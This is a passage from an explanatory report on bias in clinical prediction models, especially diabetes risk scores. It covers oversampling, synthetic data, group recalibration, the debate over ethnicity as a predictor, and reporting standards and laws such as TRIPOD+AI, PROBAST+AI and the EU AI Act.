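An ordinary model for predicting hospital deaths correctly identified 88% of the survivors but only 61% of the deaths. Across the groups and tasks that Afrose and colleagues tested, double prioritizing raised sensitivity for the rarer outcome by up to 38%. It also reduced the ratio of the best-served group's sensitivity to the worst-served group's. Afrose and colleagues assume that the labels are equally accurate in every group, and they state that neither their method nor the older ones can correct for missed diagnoses or bad measurements.

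Researchers also need to check whether a rise in sensitivity comes with more false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a group have diabetes. Adding three more copies of each case gives 80 cases among 160 records, so the group's average predicted risk rises from 20% to 50%. A clinic that kept the same threshold would find more cases because it tested more people, which it could have done by lowering the threshold instead.

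### Why copied and synthetic patients add little

Black patients made up 9.6% of the 14,681 training records in the hospital data. If they died at the average rate, about 190 of them died. Copying the record of each death 19 times would add about 3,600 records but no new patients.

The same problem affects estimates of a group's risk. If a developer copies the records of 100 people until there are 1,000 records, the software will calculate the standard error as if there were 1,000 people, which makes it too small.

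Newer methods generate artificial patients instead of copying real ones. In *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records*, Lu and Xu (2026) used a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records. They used the 130-hospital file described earlier to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In each experiment, they trained on one racial group and tested on the others.

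This method raised the AUC by about 0.02 on average compared with several existing methods. It also cut two measures of unfairness by more than a quarter: the gap between groups in the share of people flagged, and the gap in error rates. These gains came from combining the artificial patients with a second technique, which looks for patterns that stay stable between groups.

The file has 76,099 records from White patients but only 641 from Asian patients. A generator trained on those 641 records can produce thousands more, but their content comes only from the originals and the assumptions built into the generator. Artificial records may still make a model less sensitive to quirks in a small sample. Because everyone in the file already has diabetes, the study can't show whether the method would help find undiagnosed cases.

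### Recalibrating the risks for one group

If a model ranks a group's members well but its predicted risks are too high or too low, developers can correct them without retraining the model. The standard correction is

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

where logit means the log odds. The number a moves all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. Software estimates both from people in the group whose outcomes are known.

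Suppose the model predicts an average risk of 10% for a group, but 20% of its members turn out to have diabetes. If b is 1, then

a ≈ logit(20%) − logit(10%) = −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81

This multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25. A person with an old risk of 5% gets

logit(new risk) = −2.94 + 0.81 = −2.13

which is a risk of about 10.6%. (Using the averages like this is a shortcut, and software would find a slightly different a if the predictions varied a lot.) A clinic with a 10% threshold would now test people in this group whose old predicted risk was 4.7% or more.

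Recalibration needs data from fewer people than building a new model does, but it still needs a fairly large sample. With only 100 people, the observed rate of 20% could be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. The corrected risk for the person in the example could then be between about 6% and 16%.

If b is positive, recalibration also does not change the ranking of people within the group, so the AUC stays the same and the age gaps described above would remain.

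The more serious danger is that the observed rate may be wrong. For example, if 20% of a group have diabetes but doctors have found only 60% of the cases, the records will show a rate of 12%. A developer who trusts the records will conclude that a model correctly predicting an average of 20% overestimates risk, and will "correct" it with an a of about −0.61. The model would then look perfectly calibrated against the records, but someone with a true risk of 12% would get a predicted risk of 6.9% and miss out on a test at the 10% threshold.

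To avoid this, a health service could give blood tests to a random sample of the group, including people with low predicted risks, and recalibrate the model to the results. If it already had a good estimate of the detection rate, it could instead divide the recorded rate by the detection rate. With a recorded rate of 12% and a detection rate of 60%, this gives 20%. But detection varies a lot within groups, especially with how often people see a doctor, so using one detection rate for a whole group would be crude.

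### Whether to use ethnicity as a predictor

Recalibrating a model by ethnic group, or adding ethnicity as a predictor, means giving two people with otherwise identical answers different risk estimates because of their ethnicity. Researchers disagree about whether to do this.

The case for it is that risks differ between groups. In QDiabetes, the English model described earlier, Bangladeshi women had about six times the diagnosis rate of otherwise similar women in the reference group. A model that ignored this difference would greatly underestimate the risk for many of them, and they would miss tests that women at the same risk in other groups received. As the two-group example showed, more data would not fix this if the model couldn't tell the groups apart.

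One objection to using ethnicity as a predictor is that it is a poor stand-in for the things that cause diabetes, such as diet, poverty and inherited risk. The broad categories, wrong or missing records and unequal testing described in earlier sections are also reasons against using it. Critics also worry that models that include ethnicity encourage doctors to see race as a biological cause, which could distract from social causes that governments might be able to change.

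In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues examined how much clinics' decisions improve when a model uses ethnicity. They found that including it made the predicted risks substantially more accurate but improved decisions surprisingly little. Most people got the same recommendation either way. Those whose recommendation changed were mostly close to the threshold for testing, where testing and not testing are almost equally good choices.

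An example shows why the second point holds. A clinic that tests people whose predicted risk is at least 10% is willing to do 10 tests to find one case. Suppose that leaving out ethnicity lowers the predicted risk of 1,000 people from a correct 12% to 9%, so the clinic doesn't test them. It misses 120 cases but avoids 1,000 tests, which it values as much as finding 100 cases, so the net loss is equivalent to missing 20 cases.

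This is a good argument against assuming that a more accurate model must be much more useful, but it depends on the errors being small. The error was large for the Bangladeshi woman in the previous section, whose predicted risk fell from 12% to about 2% when her ethnicity was missing. At the British threshold of 5.6%, the net loss for 1,000 such women would be equivalent to 64 cases. A loss like this can go unnoticed in a population-wide average when the group is small. Developers could therefore calculate the gain separately for each group and decide whether it justifies using ethnicity.

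Leaving ethnicity out of a model's inputs doesn't guarantee that it won't affect the predictions. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, trained models to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. They first matched the patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. The AUC was 0.74 for telling Black from White patients and 0.67 for telling Hispanic from White patients.

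Much of the information about ethnicity came from pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure oxygen with light and whose readings can be affected by skin colour. In a separate comparison that left out blood pressure, the AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with oxygen measured directly in the blood. Blood pressure, which many diabetes scores use, gave an AUC of about 0.63. These AUCs are modest, and a model that infers ethnicity imprecisely can correct only part of a real difference in risk. It can also learn part of a false difference, and its developers would find that harder to notice than an explicit term for ethnic group.

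### Lower BMI cut-offs for Asian adults

Doctors already use ethnicity in a simple way when they decide whom to test. The American Diabetes Association recommends considering a test for adults who have a BMI of 25 or more and another risk factor. It lowers the BMI cut-off to 23 for Asian Americans because Asian people tend to develop diabetes at a lower BMI than White people.

Lowering the BMI cut-off for one group works like adding a term for that group to the model. If each unit of BMI adds 0.10 to the log odds of diabetes, lowering the cut-off by two units is equivalent to adding 0.20 to the log odds of everyone in the group, which multiplies their odds by about 1.2. That is small compared with the differences in QDiabetes, where Indian women had 2.9 times the diagnosis rate of the reference group. Matching that ratio would take a cut-off about 11 units lower, although more frequent testing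 of Indian women may have inflated the ratio.

Relying on self-reported BMI can also undo part of the adjustment. In the American survey described earlier, women understated their BMI by 0.8 on average, so a cut-off of 23 applied to their self-reported BMI would work more like a cut-off of 23.8 applied to measured BMI.

### Searching for groups that nobody has named

All these repairs require developers to know which group the model works poorly for. It could be a group that no column in the data identifies, such as people with a particular implant. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, then used an algorithm to look for such groups in a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays.

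A second, general-purpose image model turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing what it looked like. The algorithm combined these numbers with the first model's predictions and sorted the X-rays into 15 clusters of similar images. The researchers measured how well the first model worked in each cluster and checked which known characteristics of the patients and images were unusually common there.

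The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by known characteristics such as age, sex and race, but from 10% to 98% across the clusters. In one cluster, which contained many men with a high BMI, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Some clusters had no obvious explanation, even though the dataset contains unusually detailed patient information.

The method itself produces part of this wider range. Because the algorithm used the model's own predictions, it could group the X-rays that the model had flagged into one cluster. It did so in the cluster with 98% sensitivity and only 2% specificity, where the model flagged nearly everyone, sick or healthy. Such a cluster shows where the false alarms are, but it doesn't identify a type of patient for whom the model works badly.

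Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model for a cluster if its patients share a trait relevant to the disease, such as BMI or age. If what they share is the angle of their X-rays, the patients may need another image. In the meantime, doctors could assess the affected patients themselves.

The researchers also tried to repair the model for a cluster in which many patients had pacemakers. They retrained it to minimise its error in the worst-served group instead of its average error. Balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the improvement could be due to chance.

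### Testing everyone instead

A health service can also offer a blood test to everyone in an age range instead of using a model, so that no group misses a test because of a falsely low score. The American Diabetes Association recommends testing all adults from age 35, even those with no other risk factors.

The number of tests needed to find each case depends on how common undiagnosed diabetes is. In the Peruvian validation study, testing the people flagged by the risk score found one case for every 21 tests, while testing the rest would have found one for every 65. Among the Tswana-speaking South Africans in the previous section, about 14% had undiagnosed diabetes according to fasting glucose. Testing all of them would find about one case for every seven tests, so a model could save relatively few tests there, and a badly calibrated one could do a lot of harm.

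Even if everyone above the starting age is offered a test, people who rarely see a doctor may not come for it, and those who develop diabetes before that age would be too young. The errors in HbA1c described earlier would also remain.

A clinic could combine the two approaches by spending a year testing everyone who attends, then using the results to build or recalibrate a model. Each person tested would have a label that didn't depend on whether a doctor thought a test was worthwhile.

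## What reporting standards and laws ask about training data

Suppose a small company trains a diabetes score on an American telephone survey and offers it to a clinic to help it decide whom to test. The respondents reported their own weight, exercise and diagnoses, and the survey included no blood tests. The company's copy of the data has no column for ethnicity and no survey weights. About a third of the clinic's patients are South Asian.

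A journal, the clinic and a regulator could each question the company about its data, relying on different standards and laws. Only some of these are enforceable.

### TRIPOD+AI: describing the data

TRIPOD+AI, the checklist that supplied the nine items on which the two Kaggle files scored zero, is for researchers who publish a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, list 27 items, some of them in several parts. Several bear directly on the company's score:

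- Data source: where the training and test data came from, why the researchers chose them and how representative they are.
- Data preparation: how the researchers cleaned and checked the data, and whether they did so similarly across social groups.
- Outcome: how and when they assessed it, and whether the method was consistent across groups.
- Performance: results with confidence intervals, including results for key subgroups.
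- Use in practice: what to do when a patient's predictor values are missing or of poor quality.

Authors are supposed to say what they don't know, so readers of an honest paper from the company would learn that the survey had no blood tests and that the company couldn't report results by ethnicity.

But the company could complete every item and still have a bad score. The checklist covers how researchers describe their work, not how they do it, and Collins and colleagues state that it is not a tool for judging quality. The fairness item, for instance, calls for a description of "any approaches" the researchers used, so a company that used none has nothing to describe.

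The panel that helped choose the items was not very representative either. Of the 200 people who responded to the second survey round, 123 were from Europe, 56 from North America and one from Africa.

### PROBAST+AI: judging the model

The clinic could judge the score itself with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how they tested it. Moons and colleagues recommend the tool to health professionals considering buying or using a model, and to regulators, funders and journals.

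Some of the questions would quickly reveal the company's problems. The clinic would have to judge whether the data source was appropriate, whether the dataset was representative, and whether the people in it matched the patients it plans to score. Telephone respondents who already know they have diabetes are a poor match for patients who might have undiagnosed diabetes.

Another question is whether the developers assessed the outcome in a similar way for everyone. The clinic could easily answer "yes", because every respondent heard the same question about diagnosed diabetes. An assessor would have to know about label bias already to see that undiagnosed diabetes can be more common among people who answer "no" in one group than in another.

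PROBAST+AI's main term, "risk of bias", can also mislead. It means the risk that a study's estimate of a model's performance is systematically wrong, not that the model is unfair to a group. A study that accurately measures how badly a model works for South Asian patients could have a low risk of bias.

Yimer, Belsti and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, applied PROBAST+AI to 20 models for women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy. They had serious concerns about the applicability of 60% of the models, and only one model had undergone external validation. Even so, they rated the risk of bias as generally low. This seems generous, since only one study reported an appropriate sample size calculation, and another started with about 1,100 candidate predictors and only 55 women who developed diabetes.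 The ratings evidently depend a lot on the assessors' judgement.

### STANDING Together: documenting the dataset

Both of these tools start from a finished model or study. The STANDING Together recommendations start earlier, with the people who compile datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting datasets and 11 on using them.

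Dataset compilers should explain where the data came from, how they were sampled and what the people included were told. They should name any missing groups and say why they are missing, and report how many people have characteristics recorded as "unknown" or "other". If they merged ethnic categories, they should explain how. They should also list purposes the data should not be used for.

Good documentation for the telephone survey would include a warning that reported diagnoses miss undiagnosed diabetes. The documentation should also accompany any copies of the data. Whoever made the extract could refer to the original documentation only where it was still accurate, and would have to add that the extract omits ethnicity and the survey weights. The company would then have known about both gaps before training a model.

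Alderman and colleagues want the recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist, and they accept that some datasets can't meet all of them. When a dataset falls short, they say its compilers should explain what is missing and treat it as a possible source of harm. Users should also treat missing documentation as a limitation of the data. This is a useful default for clinics, which might otherwise assume that a dataset has no problems because none are documented.

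### How often researchers comply

Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies of models that predict outcomes for patients with covid-19 in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*. The 22 machine learning studies met an average of 28% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items.

| TRIPOD+AI item | Machine learning studies that met it |
|---|---|
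| Ethical approval | 21 of 22 |
| Limitations | 19 of 22 |
| Outcome | 8 of 22 |
| Data source | 5 of 22 |
| Data preparation | 3 of 22 |
| Missing data | 2 of 22 |
| Performance, including key subgroups | 0 of 22 |

These results can't show whether the checklist works, because all the studies were published before it. The researchers scored the other 31 studies, which used conventional statistics, against the older TRIPOD checklist, and 28 met its item on data source. This comparison favors the older methods, because the new checklist's item also covers why researchers chose the data and how representative the data are.

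The review also gives no figure for fairness, because Partheniadis and colleagues marked that item "not applicable" throughout, which removed it from the average. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, found gaps in fairness reporting, but they covered only nine studies, all of language models that extract facts from pathology reports. The review described earlier, in which none of the 45 papers used a fairness metric, is stronger evidence that researchers neglect fairness.

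Journals could require better reporting, but only four of the 53 covid-19 studies appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to authors. Future reviews should be easier to compare because *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a common scoring system.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must keep track of where the data came from and how it prepared them. It must also look for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, so a company would find it hard to justify using an American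 telephone survey for a system meant for a clinic in Rotterdam.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Ceccon and colleagues point out that it also does not specify how a provider should show that it has done enough about bias. They propose a "data bias profile", a set of measurements of under-representation, label bias and proxies (variables that reveal a person's group). The profile needs no outside data, which makes it easy to produce but limits how well it can detect missed diagnoses.

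None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, changed the timetable for the high-risk rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education from 2 December 2027.

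A score already on sale by then may be exempt for longer. The Act has a grace period, and the same amendment clarified its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In general, the high-risk rules apply to older systems only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The company therefore has a reason to launch early and change little, even if the score is badly calibrated and needs more work.

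Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, an analysis written before the final text, says that medical devices would probably have to comply with both the AI Act and device law. The provisional deal exempted machinery from direct application of the Act but did not exempt medical devices, although device companies had hoped to be subject to device law alone.

### Rules in the United States and Britain

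A 2024 US rule, 45 CFR 92.210, puts the main duty on the clinic. It applies to health organisations that receive federal money and covers any tool that supports decisions about patient care, including paper ones. The clinic must make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Clinics had to comply by 1 May 2025. In October 2025, in a separate dispute, a federal court struck down the wider regulation's protections for gender identity. A clinic should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 wording.

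The company's score uses age and sex, so the clinic would have to check it for discrimination on those grounds. It doesn't use ethnicity, so a search for tools that do would miss it, although the omission may be why it underestimates risk for South Asian patients. The same search would find QDiabetes, whose developers included ethnicity partly to avoid that error. The rule's general ban on discrimination covers both tools, but someone would first have to notice the error in the company's score.

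The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the score only if it is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors is not a device if the doctors can review the basis for its advice. A score that displays a few answers and the points for each might be exempt in this way. For AI software that is a device, the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers show how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup.

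British law also treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In 2021 the British regulator, the FDA and Health Canada published ten principles for medical devices that use machine learning. One principle is that datasets should represent the intended patients. The principles are not binding, but the Equality Act 2010 requires NHS bodies to consider how their decisions affect different ethnic groups, whether or not the tool they use is a medical device.

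| | Who is responsible | What can happen if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers who publish a model | A journal may ask for changes or reject the paper |
| PROBAST+AI | Anyone who assesses a model | Nothing directly |
| STANDING Together | People who compile or use health datasets | Nothing, unless a funder or regulator makes it a condition |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
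| 45 CFR 92.210 | Health organisations with federal funding | A federal investigation and possible loss of funding |

### What the clinic could still miss

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated. A company that develops a model might never publish a paper about it, so no journal would ask for a TRIPOD+AI checklist. A points score on paper probably isn't an AI system under the EU's definition. In the EU, a medical device is "high-risk" if it needs an outside assessment, and a model that a hospital builds for its own patients may not need one.

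A company could follow every standard and still test its score only against reported diagnoses. If it bought a version of the survey that included ethnicity, separate results for South Asian respondents would still leave out undiagnosed cases. None of these standards or laws specifically requires blood tests for a random sample of patients, the check described in the previous section.

The clinic could ask for that check as a condition of buying. If about 5% of a group have undiagnosed diabetes, the number of people it would have to test to estimate this rate to within 2 percentage points is

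n = 0.05 × 0.95 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 456

A sample of that size would show whether the average predicted risk was badly wrong for the group. But it would contain only about 23 cases, too few to judge reliably how well the score ranked people.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to strict rules is their cost. A company with five employees has no regulatory department, so the rules may favour large firms that can afford one. The EU has made some allowance for this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the amendment extended simplifications for small and medium-sized firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits.

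The cost also depends on the duty. Recording where a dataset came from costs little if the company knows. If it can't find out, it has a good reason not to sell the score. Testing hundreds of patients in each ethnic group costs much more, and a small company might reasonably share that work with the clinics that want to use its score.

Privacy is a harder problem because nobody can report results by ethnicity without recording it, and European law gives ethnicity data special protection. According to Steptoe, the amended AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. Other providers, and organisations that only use AI systems, may do so under narrower conditions. This permission would help a company that already had ethnicity data or could collect them, but the telephone survey would still lack them.

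Alderman and colleagues suggest publishing only group totals when individual records could identify or endanger people. Totals are enough to calculate a representation ratio, but not to check a model's predictions for each group. The organisation that holds the individual records could run the model on them and release only the results.

Developers may plausibly fill in the forms and leave their models as they were, and none of the compliance reviews above tested whether better reporting led to better models. Even so, a completed form can help someone else find a fault. Alderman and colleagues describe an American algorithm for allocating health care whose developers used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had historically given them too few resources. The developers could have truthfully written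 "health-care costs" under "outcome" and changed nothing, but an alert reader would have known from that entry where to look. Once researchers had found the bias, it could be reduced by reformulating the algorithm.
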